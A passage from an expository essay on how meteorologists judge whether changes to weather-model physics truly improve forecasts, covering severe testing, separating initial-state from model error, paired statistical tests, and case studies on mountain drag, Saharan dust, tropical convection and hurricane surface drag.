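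She uses this to answer the complaint that modellers tune their way to success. Adjusting a model until it reproduces one variable may be easy, but the change is likely to disturb others. In Lloyd and Parker, she cites a 2008 comparison of climate models in which accuracy in one variable usually did not imply equal accuracy in another. Her best example is the tropopause, the boundary between the lowest layer of the atmosphere and the stratosphere. Benjamin Santer and colleagues found in 2003 that simulated changes in its height closely matched the observed ones. Developers do not use those changes when they build or adjust models, so tuning is a poor explanation of the match.

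The weak point in applying this to forecast scores is the assumption that the scores are independent. A centre may report better forecasts of 500 hPa height, wind and surface pressure, but these quantities are linked by geostrophic balance. Once the height forecasts have improved, the wind forecasts will probably improve too, whether or not M is right. If the second improvement has a probability of 0.95 when M is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, it raises belief in M only from 67% to 68%. A long table of improved scores may therefore provide little more evidence than its first row. Better forecasts of rain, checked against radar, and of cloud tops, checked against satellite images, would together provide more evidence, although they are not fully independent either.

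### Severe tests

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo assesses evidence without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. She holds that a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Premise 4 sets a similar requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker applied Mayo's idea to simulation in 2008. Parker complained that much model evaluation consists of "little more than" setting output beside observations, and she wanted scientists to list the errors that commonly arise in simulation and check for each of them.

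The severity of a test depends on the whole procedure, not just the final result. Suppose developers try 20 worthless changes to a convection formula, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one will appear to help is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only the change that did best would make a weak test look severe. Testing that change on dates not used to select it would be a better check.

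Syrjänen (2022) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that the timing of a prediction matters less than whether the result follows from the theory or had to be worked in by hand. He reviews the arguments for counting only predictions made before the event and rejects that view. A formula deserves some credit if it produces less rain in dry regions because of its general dependence on humidity, even if the developer already knew about those regions. A formula with a separate rain correction for each region deserves almost none. Live forecasts still have an advantage, but a live forecast from a heavily tuned model can succeed for the same bad reasons as a hindcast.

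### What strong evidence would look like

A test is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* gives an example from a study of nomadic herdsmen in northern Cameroon, who negotiate with farmers for access to pasture. In one model the herdsmen considered only cost, while in another they remembered which farmers had agreed or refused before. Real herdsmen maintain social ties across many villages, and only the model with memory reproduced this pattern.

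A comparable test of the humidity term would start with a rival explanation, that the model produces too much convective rain and the term helps only by suppressing convection. In that case, a uniform increase in entrainment, tuned with equal care, should do about as well. If dry air does weaken storms, the version with the humidity term should have a larger advantage where the air at middle levels is dry than where it is moist. Cloud tops in the dry regions should also be lower, as in satellite images. The meteorologists would write down these expectations before running the forecasts, then check them against radar and satellite data instead of the centre's own analysis.

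If the pattern appeared, it would be strong evidence that dry air weakens deep convection at the scales the model represents. With the probabilities used above, its absence would lower belief in that effect from 50% to 18%, while a tuned model's failure to improve its average score would lower it only to 40%.

Even this test would not fully identify the mechanism. Dry air dilutes the rising plume, but it also evaporates falling rain, which cools the air and strengthens the downdraughts. A model could have the right overall sensitivity to humidity and still have the wrong contribution from each process. To separate the two effects, meteorologists would need to observe the downdraughts themselves.

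ECMWF's 2026 rain upgrade meets only part of this standard. The inland movement of showers is a fairly distinctive pattern, since few other errors would keep rain at a coastline. But the upgrade also changed other parts of the model, so comparing the old and new versions does not satisfy premise 2. A run that changed only the rain treatment would be much better evidence.

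## Separating faulty physics from a faulty starting state

A forecast can go wrong because the model is wrong or because it starts from the wrong state, a distinction Bjerknes had made by 1911. If the starting state was at fault, a failed forecast is no evidence against the model's physics. Similarly, a better forecast may be due entirely to better observations. This matters most when interpreting the long record of rising forecast skill, because forecasting centres improved their observations, data assimilation and models during the same decades.

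### How small errors grow

In 1963 Edward Lorenz showed that two runs of a chaotic model can start almost identically and end up completely different. While an error is small, it grows in proportion to its size, so it doubles in a fixed time T:

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here E₀ is the error in the starting state. *Model error in weather forecasting* (Orrell, Smith and colleagues, 2001) takes T to be about 2.5 days, following Lorenz. An error of 8 m in 500 hPa height then grows to 32 m after 5 days and 128 m after 10. By then the forecast is almost worthless, because two unrelated weather maps typically differ by 133 m. That figure is √2 times the typical size of height anomalies, which *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) gives as 94 m.

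Under this law, halving the starting error always gains another 2.5 days, so better observations could extend forecasts without limit. In 1969 Lorenz identified a stronger limit. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow much faster. An error in a few clouds soon spoils the forecast of those clouds, then of the storm around them, and eventually of the large-scale flow. Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05*, describe such growth with the law

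dE/dt = a E^(1−b)

where a and b are positive constants. The smaller the error, the faster it grows relative to its size. It reaches a limiting value E_lim after a time E_lim^b/(ab) even if the starting error is vanishingly small. The table compares the two laws for a limit of 133 m, with b set to 0.5 for illustration and a chosen so that the top row agrees.

| Starting error (m) | Days to reach the limit, fixed doubling time | Days to reach the limit, faster growth of small errors |
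|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4.2 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 2.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| Almost zero | No limit | 13.3 |

Bednář and Kantz also ran a highly simplified model of the atmosphere in which all the motions were large. Two nearly identical runs stayed close for about 30 days. When they added motions at two smaller scales, the runs separated after about 10 days.

Full weather models show similar diminishing returns. Rodwell, Chevallier and colleagues (2024), in *Workshop On Diagnostics For Global Weather Prediction*, describe experiments by Tobias Selz with ICON, a model in which tiny errors grow rapidly, unlike in some learned models. Selz treated the model as perfect and reduced the errors in its starting state. Better values for the large-scale flow could extend today's forecasts by perhaps three days, and perfect values for the small convective motions could add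 only one more day.

### Two models and two analyses

On 7 March 2016, ECMWF issued a six-day forecast that failed badly over Europe. It missed the onset of a blocking high, a nearly stationary area of high pressure that diverts passing storms, and its temperatures for north-western Europe were far off. The American forecast from the same day was much better, but that alone does not show that the American model had better physics.

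*Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this by running a third model from both centres' analyses. The model, from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, shared many of its parameterisations with the American centre's model. It produced much the same error over Europe as ECMWF's own model when it started from ECMWF's analysis, but a much smaller one when it started from the American analysis. The error therefore came mainly from the starting state.

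They repeated the comparison for 73 dates over a year and scored every forecast against a British analysis to avoid favouring either centre. Five to seven days ahead, the GFDL model and ECMWF's model had similar errors in 500 hPa height when both started from ECMWF's analysis. Both did significantly better than the forecasts that started from the American analysis. The starting state remained the main cause of differences in RMSE for at least eight days, or five days for rain, but the model largely determined the bias.

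The physics also mattered more in some places than in others. Over North America, forecasts that started from the same analysis often diverged soon after the air crossed the Rockies. In the seven cases where the ECMWF and GFDL models separated fastest, a trough was typically passing over the mountains. Most of the mountain drag in ECMWF's model comes from its formula for turbulence over small hills, while in the GFDL model most comes from gravity waves and blocked flow. Magnusson and colleagues consider this difference a plausible cause of the divergence. The location of the divergence is better evidence about a mechanism than the average score, because the forecasts separated where the two models' drag formulas differ most.

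Magnusson and colleagues point out that keeping a model close to the analysis in one region can show where a forecast error began, but not whether faulty physics or a faulty starting state caused it. Bauer and colleagues used this method to trace a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to the tropical East Pacific, where there are few wind observations. When they kept the model close to the analysis there throughout the forecast, the error over Europe fell by about half. But this procedure corrects any faulty physics in the region as well as any faulty starting values.

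Exchanging analyses cannot reveal a mistake common to both models. If both entrain too little dry air into their thunderstorms, both may go wrong in the same way whichever analysis they start from. *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, by Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth, opens with Wittgenstein's image of a man who buys extra copies of his newspaper to check that its news is true. Magnusson and colleagues conclude only that two very different models were of similar quality, not that the choice of model makes no difference.

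### Comparing a model with itself

In 1982 Lorenz published a method that needs only one model. Monday's three-day forecast and Tuesday's two-day forecast are both for Thursday and use the same equations, so any difference between them must come from their starting states. The growth of this difference from day to day therefore shows how fast starting errors would grow if the model were perfect.

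The forecaster then compares this with the growth of real errors. Suppose that a difference of 15 m between two runs typically becomes 20 m a day later, while a real error of 15 m becomes 23 m. The extra 3 m is a rough estimate of what the model's faults add in a day. Dalcher and Kalnay put this idea into an equation in 1987:

dE/dt = (λE + β)(1 − E/E_lim)

λ is the rate at which existing errors grow, and β is the error that the model adds even when E is zero. The last bracket slows the growth as the forecast approaches the limit.

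The interpretation of β is the weak point. Bednář and Kantz note that other researchers use the same term for errors that spread upwards from very small motions, which would occur even with a perfect model. A model whose grid is too coarse for thunderstorms also lacks the rapid error growth they cause. Its runs therefore diverge too slowly, which makes real errors seem to grow suspiciously fast. *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) warns that the result can depend on how one defines and splits the error, and can lead to wrong conclusions.

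### Rerunning the past with a frozen model

ECMWF's frozen baseline systems can also help to separate the causes of past progress. These systems are not upgraded, so any improvement in their forecasts must have another cause.

Thorpe compared ECMWF's operational forecasts with those of ERA-Interim, which uses a version of the model from 2006–2007 on an 80 km grid. From 2001 to early 2013, the anomaly correlation of the six-day forecast rose by about 7.5% per decade in the operational system and 1.5% in ERA-Interim. Better observations alone account for about a fifth of the operational increase, and upgrades to the forecasting system probably account for most of the rest. That share may be an underestimate, since an old assimilation system cannot make full use of new instruments.

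The frozen forecasts also helped explain why progress seemed to halt after 2009. The weather was easier to predict between mid-2009 and mid-2011, so both the operational model and the frozen one scored unusually well, which made the following years look disappointing. The operational model was still improving relative to the frozen one.

Better observations matter more for the worst forecasts. Rodwell and colleagues report that the number of very poor six-day forecasts for Europe fell over 40 years even when the forecasts were made with ERA5's fixed model. Part of this fall may be statistical, because a small improvement in the average forecast can greatly reduce the number of extreme failures.

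However, a frozen system holds the assimilation method, the grid and the parameterisations fixed together, so it does not isolate the physics. The remaining four-fifths could in principle be due to any of the three.

### Ensemble spread as a check

An ensemble offers another test. If its starting states cover the real uncertainty and its model is right, the actual weather should look like just another member. For an ensemble of N members, the average squared error of the ensemble mean should then equal

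(1 + 1/N) × the average variance among the members

Suppose the typical spread of a 51-member ensemble is 40 m, but the typical error of its mean is 50 m. The squared error is 2,500 m², and the spread accounts for only about 1,630 m² of it, which leaves an error of about 30 m unexplained. A related check is to count how often the observed value falls outside the whole ensemble, which should happen about 4% of the time with 51 members.

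A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in the model or in starting states that the centre made too similar. A good match is not conclusive either, because developers can enlarge the perturbations until the spread is right. Smith (2006) argues in *Predictability past, predictability present* that when the model is non-linear, one can evaluate a probability forecasting system only as a whole.

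Deliberately varying the physics does not fully solve the problem. Forecasting centres can estimate the typical error of an observation, but Allen and colleagues argue that nobody can sample "all possible models", because there is no general way to measure how far apart two models are. An ensemble that varies 20 uncertain numbers in a model's equations will miss an error in the structure of those equations.

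### The dispute over the first three days

Orrell and colleagues, two of whom worked at ECMWF, thought that research on chaos had drawn attention away from faulty models. They argued in 2001 that model error dominates forecast error for about the first three days.

Researchers measured a quantity they called drift in ECMWF's model. They ran the model for six hours from an analysis, recorded how the result differed from the next analysis, and then started again from that next analysis. After the first day, they used 24-hour runs. Finally, they added up the signed differences for all the model variables. Because each run started afresh, errors in the starting state had little time to grow. If the sum was still as large as the error of an ordinary three-day forecast, the model itself seemed to be responsible.

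The sum was almost as large. The group measured errors in total energy, which combines wind and temperature at all levels, and found an average drift of 315 units in 24 hours. The errors of successive days had an average correlation of only 0.081, so they added up like the steps of a drunkard who keeps changing direction:

drift after n days = 315 × √(1.162n − 0.162)

This gives 574 units after three days, compared with 945 if every day's error had pointed the same way. The errors of real forecasts followed the curve closely, rising fast at first and then more slowly. Starting errors that double every 2.5 days would instead rise slowly at first and then faster.

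The shape of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analyses contain errors. Each short run starts from one slightly wrong analysis and is compared with another. The group concedes in a footnote that analysis errors can produce non-exponential growth even with a perfect model, and that the cause of the slowing needed more study.

The result also depends on the measure. For 500 hPa height, the drift usually dominated for only about a day. Orrell and colleagues correctly reply that height at one level does not fully describe the atmosphere. But most of the historical record of skill is for 500 hPa height, so the three-day figure does not apply to that record.

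Earlier studies had started models from each other's analyses and found that skill could depend more on the starting state than on the model. Orrell and colleagues answered that the models might share the same errors. The 2019 experiment added evidence for the importance of the starting state but did not rule out shared errors. The disagreement was partly due to different measurements, since Orrell and colleagues compared the drift with the whole forecast error, while the exchange experiments compared the errors of two good forecasting systems.

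Leonard Smith, one of the 2001 group, had proposed a more direct test, which checks whether a model can shadow the weather. A model does this if at least one of its runs stays consistent with the observations, within their margin of error, for a given period. If such a run exists, a different starting state could have corrected the forecast. If there is none, the model must be faulty, because no change to the starting state would have been enough.

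The group derived a simple estimate of how long shadowing can last. A run can start on one side of the real weather and drift across to the other, so it can drift up to about twice the permitted distance. ECMWF's ensemble perturbations were typically about 45 units, and using that as the permitted distance allows a drift of 90. The average drift in six hours was 138 units, so the model should stop shadowing the real weather after about four hours.

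That figure is an estimate from the drift, so it has the same weakness. The group searched directly for shadowing runs, but only for two coarse versions of ECMWF's model, using a finer version in place of the real weather. For a forecast from 15 October 1999, a computer made 50 successive adjustments to each starting state. The two-day error fell from about 168 to 114 units in the coarser model and from 114 to 82 in the other. About 70% of the error remained, which is good evidence that the coarse models were at fault, although a better search might have removed more. Smith wrote in 2006 that how long operational models can shadow the weather was still of key interest.

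Orrell and colleagues made a good case that model error was too large to ignore in the first days of a forecast, but they did not show that it was the main cause of error in real forecasts of 500 hPa height. A long shadowing time would not prove that the physics was right either, since a shifted starting state can compensate for a wrong formula.

### How much of the gain belongs to physics

In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) combined the error-growth equation with the frozen ERA-Interim forecasts to explain three decades of progress. They found that model improvements contributed most, and that better starting states also contributed a lot around 2000. Additional observations contributed less, although the frozen forecasts covered only the satellite era. Magnusson and colleagues later described the same study as finding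 similar contributions from the model and the starting state. They place the fastest progress between 1995 and 2005, when ECMWF introduced variational assimilation and made better use of satellite data.

More recently, Bednář and Kantz estimated the size of the model's errors rather than its share of the gain. They calculate that model error in ECMWF's system fell by 40% between 1987 and 2011, while errors in the starting state came to grow faster. One likely reason is that finer grids include more of the small motions in which errors multiply quickly, so making a model more realistic can also make it more sensitive to errors in its starting state.

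A reasonable but rough estimate is therefore that improvements to the model account for about half of the rise in 500 hPa skill. How much of that half came from better physics is unknown, because the model includes the grid and the numerical methods as well as the parameterisations. Faster computers made much of the improvement in the grid possible.

Some of the other half also comes from better physics, because a better model produces a better analysis. In the earlier temperature example, the background had a typical error of 1 degree and the thermometer 2 degrees. If the errors are independent, the analysis has a typical error of 0.89 degrees. If better physics reduces the background error to 0.8 degrees, the analysis error falls to 0.74 degrees with the same thermometer. A study that divides the gain between model and starting state would count this improvement under the starting state.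 Bauer and colleagues add that a more accurate model lets the centre use more observations, which improves the forecasts further.

The historical record is decent evidence that the models as a whole have become more accurate, but it cannot show that any particular formula has, because the improvement in forecasts came from thousands of changes to the models, data assimilation and observations.

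## Changing one process and repeating the forecasts

To test whether a formula improves forecasts, developers take two versions of a model that differ in one process, run both for the same past dates, and score both against the same reference.

The dates must match because some weather is much harder to predict than other weather. Suppose five forecasts of 500 hPa height have these RMSEs, in metres:

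| Version | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 55 | 72 | 48 | 65 | 56 |
| New | 38 | 54 | 69 | 47 | 62 | 54 |
| Difference | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The average gain of 2 m looks trivial beside the differences between dates. A test that treated the first two rows as unrelated samples would give the gain a standard error of about 8 m and find nothing. A paired test uses only the differences, which have an average d of −2 m and a standard deviation s of 1 m:

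t = d / (s / √n) = −2 / (1 / √5) ≈ −4.5

With five independent pairs, luck alone would put t beyond ±2.8 only 5% of the time, so this gain is statistically significant.

However, forecasts that start a few hours apart are not independent. If successive differences have a correlation r that decays steadily as they get further apart, n forecasts carry about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.6, 124 forecasts count as 31, which doubles the standard error. Rodwell and Jung's *Understanding the Local and Global Impacts of Model Physics Changes* uses a paired test with a correction of this kind.

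Developers also have to choose the starting states. If both versions start from the same analysis, only the forecast model differs. But the old version helped produce that analysis, so the new one may look worse in the first hours only because it moves away from the old version's typical behavior. Rodwell and Jung therefore ran the data assimilation separately with each version. This makes the comparison fairer at short lead times, but the result then includes the change's effect on the analysis.

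A significant gain shows that the change improved the forecasts, but not that it did so for the intended reason. Checking where and when the forecasts improved, and in which direction they moved, helps to establish the reason. Suppose adding drag cuts the squared error by 20% in the lee of mountain ranges, an area that covers 2% of the map. If errors are about the same size everywhere, the average falls by only 0.4%. Many unrelated changes, including a little extra smoothing, could lower the average by that much, but few would confine the gain to the lee of mountains. The direction matters because the squared error could fall because the winds became weaker, as extra drag should make them, or only because they became smoother.

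An effect is easier to trace to its cause early in a forecast, while it is still local, which is why some developers examine the first few time steps. In ECMWF's forecasts for the winter of 2007–08, Rodwell and Jung found that 500 hPa temperatures were already too high over much of the tropics after one day. By days five and ten the average errors were larger, but they formed a more complicated pattern and were statistically significant over a smaller area.

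### Waves over mountains

Stable air flowing over hills sets off gravity waves, which can travel far upwards and slow the wind where they break. In the early 1980s, global models had no formula for this drag, and many of the hills responsible were too narrow for the grid to represent. The models' winter westerlies in the Northern Hemisphere were too strong, and finer grids made this error worse.

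In *An Overview of the Past, Present and Future of Gravity-Wave Drag Parametrization*, Kim, Eckermann and Chun recount that modellers first suspected that the error came from too little friction at the ground. They soon gave up this explanation, mainly because friction is hard to increase in the stable air of winter, when the error was largest. Increasing friction globally also made the westerlies around Antarctica too weak.

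In 1986 Palmer, Shutts and Swinbank added a formula for mountain-wave drag to the UK Met Office's model. This weakened the westerlies, as intended. *The northern hemisphere tropospheric response to changes in the gravity-wave drag scheme* (Stephenson, 1994) reports that the upper air over the Arctic also became warmer, which reduced a second error. Drag on the mid-latitude stratospheric winds had set off a slow circulation that carried air north and then down, and compression warmed the air as it sank. The Arctic warming is better evidence for the mechanism than the weaker westerlies, which almost any added drag would have produced.

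Wave drag had independent support before anyone tried it in a forecast. The American meteorologist Douglas Lilly had proposed in 1972 that it might control the strength of the westerlies, and aircraft had since measured how much momentum the waves carried over the Rockies. Van Niekerk (2023), in *Accounting for the three-dimensional nature of mountain waves*, considers the linear theory of these waves relatively well verified against models and observations.

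The strength of the drag was less certain. Chouinard, Béland and McFarlane (1986), in *A simple gravity wave drag parametrization for use in medium-range weather forecast*, calculated the force on each square metre of ground as

τ = α ρ N h V

where ρ is the density of the air, V the wind speed near the ground, and N a measure of how strongly the air resists vertical displacement. The height h is twice the standard deviation of the terrain that the grid misses. For hills with h = 1,000 m, a wind of 10 m/s and typical values of ρ and N, the force is about 1 newton per square metre. That result depends on α = 0.01, a value the Canadian group found by trial and error. They acknowledged that it gave somewhat more drag than aircraft typically measured.

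Their experiment also tested a rival remedy, envelope orography, which raises the model's mountains in proportion to the unresolved peaks, in some areas by as much as 2 km. This strengthens the large, stationary waves that mountains create in the westerlies, without any formula for breaking gravity waves. The group ran four versions of the model, making seven-day forecasts from ten dates in the winter of 1978–79. With either remedy, the RMSE over the Northern Hemisphere reached 100 m about half a day later than in the standard version, so that score could not distinguish between the two explanations.

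The average errors at particular places differed more. The table gives the error in 500 hPa height on day seven at two of the main error centres.

| Version | Western Europe (m) | Rockies (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −179 | −163 |
| Raised mountains | −120 | −141 |
| Wave drag | −94 | −151 |
| Both | −69 | −131 |

Wave drag helped more over Europe, while raised mountains helped more over the Rockies. For the first three days, the forecasts with wave drag had the smallest RMSE, and those with raised mountains were worse than those from the standard version. Wave drag also did more to move the jet stream south towards its observed position. Both changes made the error over northern Siberia worse, and an error of 132 m near the Aral Sea hardly changed. Chouinard and colleagues used only ten dates and gave no significance test. But McFarlane, Girard and Shantz (1986), in *Reduction of Systematic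 Errors In NWP and General Circulation Models*, compared the same two changes and also found that wave drag was more effective.

In an American experiment, described in *The Effect of a Gravity Wave Drag Parameterization Scheme*, Helfand, Jusem and colleagues (1986) followed Palmer's design and gained about 12 hours of skill. Errors fell immediately in the stratosphere, but in the middle and lower troposphere they fell only after about five days, once the drag above had set up a north–south circulation. That delay fits the mechanism Palmer and his colleagues had described, whereas a correction that acted mainly at the ground should have reduced errors there first.

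The forecasts were much poorer evidence about the details of the formula. ECMWF adopted the Met Office scheme in 1986 and its forecasts improved. Stephenson reports that 90-day runs later revealed too much drag at high levels, and in 1989 the centre moved much of the drag below 800 hPa, about 2 km up. The forecasts had improved despite this substantial error because the old model, which had no wave drag, was worse.

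Stephenson compared three vertical distributions of the drag in 120-day runs that all used the same formula for the force at the ground. The 1986 version slowed the wind over land by up to 8 m/s per day at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, and the 1989 version by less than 2 m/s per day. A third version spread the drag evenly from the ground to the top of the model. Weakening the upper drag cooled the air near the Arctic tropopause by more than 10 K, whereas Palmer's group had found warming when they added it. But the second and third versions produced almost the same winds and temperatures in the troposphere. Average tropospheric winds can therefore help to test the amount of drag high up, but they are a poor guide to where the waves break lower down.

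Direct measurements were more useful for this. Lott and Miller (1997), in *A new subgrid-scale orographic drag parametrization*, added a formula for the drag that hills exert when they block air near the ground. Whenever the wind across the Pyrenees was strong, the forecast drag matched the drag that a field campaign measured there. The new version, with mountains at their ordinary height, also forecast better than one with raised mountains and the old wave drag. By then there was good reason, beyond the forecast score, to prefer explicit drag to taller mountains.

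### Dust over the Sahara

ECMWF's model treats airborne dust as a fixed background that scatters and absorbs sunlight. Until October 2003 it used one map for the whole year, with the thickest dust over the Sahara. A different map for each month then replaced it. The July map had less than half as much dust over the Sahara, and its maximum was over the Somali peninsula and the Arabian Sea.

The optical depth d measures how much light the particles intercept, and a fraction e^(−d) of the direct beam passes through. Halving the depth from the old maximum of 0.74 would raise that fraction from 48% to 69%. Desert dust absorbs about 11% of the light it intercepts and scatters the rest, so for a vertical beam, halving the dust reduces the absorbed share from about 6% to 3.5%. The air at the height of the dust receives less heat, and the ground receives more.

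This should affect the African easterly jet, a wind a few kilometres above West Africa that helps to organise the region's storms. The jet exists because of the strong contrast in surface temperature between the desert and the land to its south (Diongue, Parker and colleagues, 2002, *Jet2000 experiment*). Tompkins, Cardinali and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of aerosol climatology on forecasts of the African Easterly Jet*, found that the new dust map improved forecasts of the jet. They checked the forecasts against ECMWF's analyses and against dropsondes, instruments that aircraft release to measure the air as they fall. Regular soundings over the Sahara are sparse, so the analyses there depend more on the model, and the dropsondes provide a more independent check.

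The experiment isolates one process unusually well because dust in this version of the model could not alter cloud droplets, so every difference between the forecasts had to begin with the dust's effect on sunlight. Rodwell and Jung ran 124 five-day forecasts with each map, starting every six hours from 26 June to 26 July 2004. In the first hours, convection over the North African monsoon region was slightly stronger with the new map, because the ground was warmer and the air above it cooler. By day five it was weaker, so a developer who looked only at that day would have wrongly concluded that the new map's direct effect was to weaken convection. The cooler air had by then begun to sink and spread out near the ground, which reduced the flow of moisture into the region.

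Rodwell and Jung also simulated 40 summers, from 1962 to 2001, with each map. With the old map, the model produced too much rain on the northern side of the African monsoon and had errors in the winds over the subtropical Atlantic and the flow south of South Africa. With the new map, all three errors largely disappeared, while errors in most other places stayed about the same. The main exception was the rainfall error off the north-eastern coast of South America, which got worse.

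The proposed explanation for the distant effects relies on the theory of equatorial waves. A change in tropical heating sends out waves that travel along the equator and can strengthen or suppress rain far away. Weaker convection over Africa should produce rising motion over the Indian Ocean, and rain near the west coast of India did increase, by about 5 mm per day. The theory makes this explanation plausible, but the new map had also added dust over the Arabian Sea, next to the extra rain. A third run that changed the dust only over Africa would show how much of the effect near India came from the change over Africa.

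There was independent evidence for the new dust map before it improved the forecasts. Researchers had built it from simulations of how winds raise and carry dust, and it agreed reasonably well with ground instruments that measure how much sunlight the particles block. This evidence was not overwhelming, because the two maps differed by about as much as the uncertainty in the amount of dust. Another change, such as wetter soil south of the desert, could also have improved the forecast of the jet by altering the same temperature contrast. A score for the jet could not distinguish the two explanations, but temperature soundings could, because wetter soil would not cool the air at the height of the dust.

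### Convection and the Madden-Julian oscillation

The Madden-Julian oscillation is a large area of tropical cloud and rain that drifts east along the equator at about 10 m/s, followed by an area of unusually dry weather. A full circuit takes roughly 30 to 60 days. The pattern used to disappear during monthly forecasts with ECMWF's model, even when it was strong in the starting state.

In November 2007 the centre changed the term used as an example earlier, making the entrainment of air into deep convective clouds depend on the humidity of their surroundings. Bechtold, Köhler and colleagues (2008), in *Advances in simulating atmospheric variability with the ECMWF model*, reported that the oscillation now kept a realistic strength through monthly forecasts, although it travelled too slowly. Weather systems elsewhere also became more vigorous. Forecasts for the middle latitudes improved even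 though greater variability usually raises the squared error, so smoothing cannot explain the improvement.

The upgrade in that comparison also introduced a variable adjustment time for convection and altered the mixing of heat and momentum higher up. In *Understanding advances in the simulation of intraseasonal variability in the ECMWF model*, Hirons, Inness and colleagues (2013) repeated the forecasts with different versions of the physics to separate the effects of these changes. They found that the new entrainment formula was responsible for the better simulation of the oscillation.

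They also examined the steps in between. With the revised formula, clouds in dry surroundings took in dry air and stopped growing at lower levels, where they moistened the air instead of raining heavily. Moisture could then build up until the air was ready for deep convection. The old formula had let deep clouds form too easily, which used up the moisture before a large wet area could develop. This explains why the change affected a slow oscillation in particular. Observers can check each step by measuring humidity and cloud tops.

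The humidity term had good support from research that did not rely on the Madden-Julian oscillation or on forecast scores. *Sensitivity of moist convection to environmental humidity* (Derbyshire, Beau and colleagues, 2004) compared fine-resolution simulations with surrounding air at 25% to 90% relative humidity. Convection was deep in the moistest case and shallow in the driest, and the formulas used in coarse models generally responded too weakly to humidity.

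Still, other changes to a model can also strengthen the oscillation. In 1988 Tokioka and colleagues produced a similar oscillation in a Japanese model by setting a minimum entrainment rate, which also holds back deep convection. The forecasts are therefore much stronger evidence that deep tropical convection needs moist surroundings than that it depends on humidity exactly as the formula specifies. The simulated oscillation's slow speed also suggests that the model still represented part of it wrongly. Rodwell and Jung likewise found that tropical waves in the revised model agreed reasonably well with observations, but that the model had too much activity at low frequencies.

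### Drag on hurricane winds

Wind exerts a force on the sea, and the sea slows the wind in return. Models calculate the force per square metre as

τ = ρ C_D U²

where U is the wind speed at a height of 10 m and C_D is the drag coefficient. In moderate winds the coefficient increases with wind speed, because the waves grow and the surface becomes rougher. Direct measurements did not extend to hurricanes, so modellers extrapolated the rise.

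Powell, Vickery and Reinhold (2003), in *Reduced drag coefficient for high wind speeds in tropical cyclones*, replaced the extrapolation with data. They used 331 wind profiles from dropsondes that aircraft had released into hurricanes between 1997 and 1999. Near the surface, the wind increases with the logarithm of height, and a steeper increase means more drag. If the wind is 40 m/s at 10 m and 50 m/s at 100 m, for example, the friction velocity is

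u* = 0.4 × (50 − 40) / ln(100/10) ≈ 1.74 m/s

and C_D = (u*/U)² ≈ 0.0019. The measured force stopped rising at about hurricane strength, 33 m/s, instead of growing as the extrapolation had implied.

ECMWF lowered the drag at very high wind speeds in cycle 47r1 of its model, which became operational in June 2020. Before that, the winds in the model's strongest tropical cyclones were too weak for the storms' central pressure. Reducing the drag strengthened these winds and made the relation between wind and pressure more realistic. The change had little direct effect on forecasts of ordinary weather, in which winds almost never reach such speeds.

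Faster winds alone would be weak evidence, because other changes could produce them. In Kerry Emanuel's theory, the square of a hurricane's maximum possible wind is proportional to C_K/C_D, where C_K governs how readily the storm takes up heat and moisture from the sea. Lowering C_D by 30% raises the maximum wind by about 20%, and so does raising C_K by 43%. A finer grid can also strengthen the winds, because a grid with 9 km spacing blurs the narrow ring where they peak.

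The relation between wind and pressure helps to distinguish these explanations. A greater supply of heat and moisture should deepen the storm, so the central pressure would fall as the winds rose. Lower drag acts more directly on the near-surface wind at a given pressure, which ECMWF's model had been getting wrong. Lowering the drag could still compensate for some of the blurring by the grid, so a developer working only from forecast scores might lower it too far. The dropsonde measurements limit how far it can reasonably be lowered, although estimates of drag in such winds are scattered.

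### One change inside an upgrade

Forecasting centres usually introduce many changes at once, and the combined gain need not equal the sum of the gains from each change alone. In the Canadian mountain experiment, wave drag alone reduced the error over western Europe by 85 m, and raised mountains alone reduced it by 59 m. The version with both reduced it by 110 m, less than the sum of 144 m. This was partly because the combined version raised the mountains less, but also because the two changes corrected some of the same error. Whichever change was added second would therefore have reduced the error by less than it did alone.

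A more reliable method is to add the change to the old version and, separately, remove it from the new one. If the change produces the same local improvement in both versions, that improvement does not depend much on the rest of the upgrade.

Both comparisons would help show what the rain revision in ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade contributed on its own. Developers could test the revision further by sorting the paired forecasts by wind direction. The revision should move rain inland when the wind blows onshore, move it out to sea when the wind blows offshore, and hardly move it on calm days. An equal gain in all three conditions would suggest that something else had improved the forecast.

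## Testing physics in the first hours of a forecast

Several days into a forecast, the model's processes have all affected one another, and an error can reverse. Matsukawa, Rodríguez and Milton (2025), in *Process-based diagnostics using atmospheric budget analysis and nudging technique*, describe such a case in the UK Met Office's model. They made 90 forecasts, each 15 days long, for the winter of 2018–19. In the lower stratosphere over the northern middle latitudes, the west winds were at first too weak, mainly because of the formula for gravity-wave drag, but later too strong. The air near the tropical tropopause was too warm, mostly because of radiation, and the larger temperature contrast with higher latitudes helped speed up the winds. Keeping the tropical temperatures close to the analysis significantly reduced the later error. A developer who looked only at the later winds might have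 added drag and made the original fault worse.

In the first few hours of a forecast, the effects of a faulty formula are still mostly local, and each simulated process acts on air close to its real state. A fault in the convection formula should therefore appear mainly where there is convection.

### The average correction and the average drift

Forecasting centres get a measure of these early errors from every cycle of data assimilation. Let A_i be the temperature at some place in the i-th analysis, and let F_i be the six-hour forecast that starts from the previous analysis and serves as the background for this one. The forecast's drift is D_i = F_i − A_(i−1), and the analysis increment is I_i = A_i − F_i. Adding the two gives

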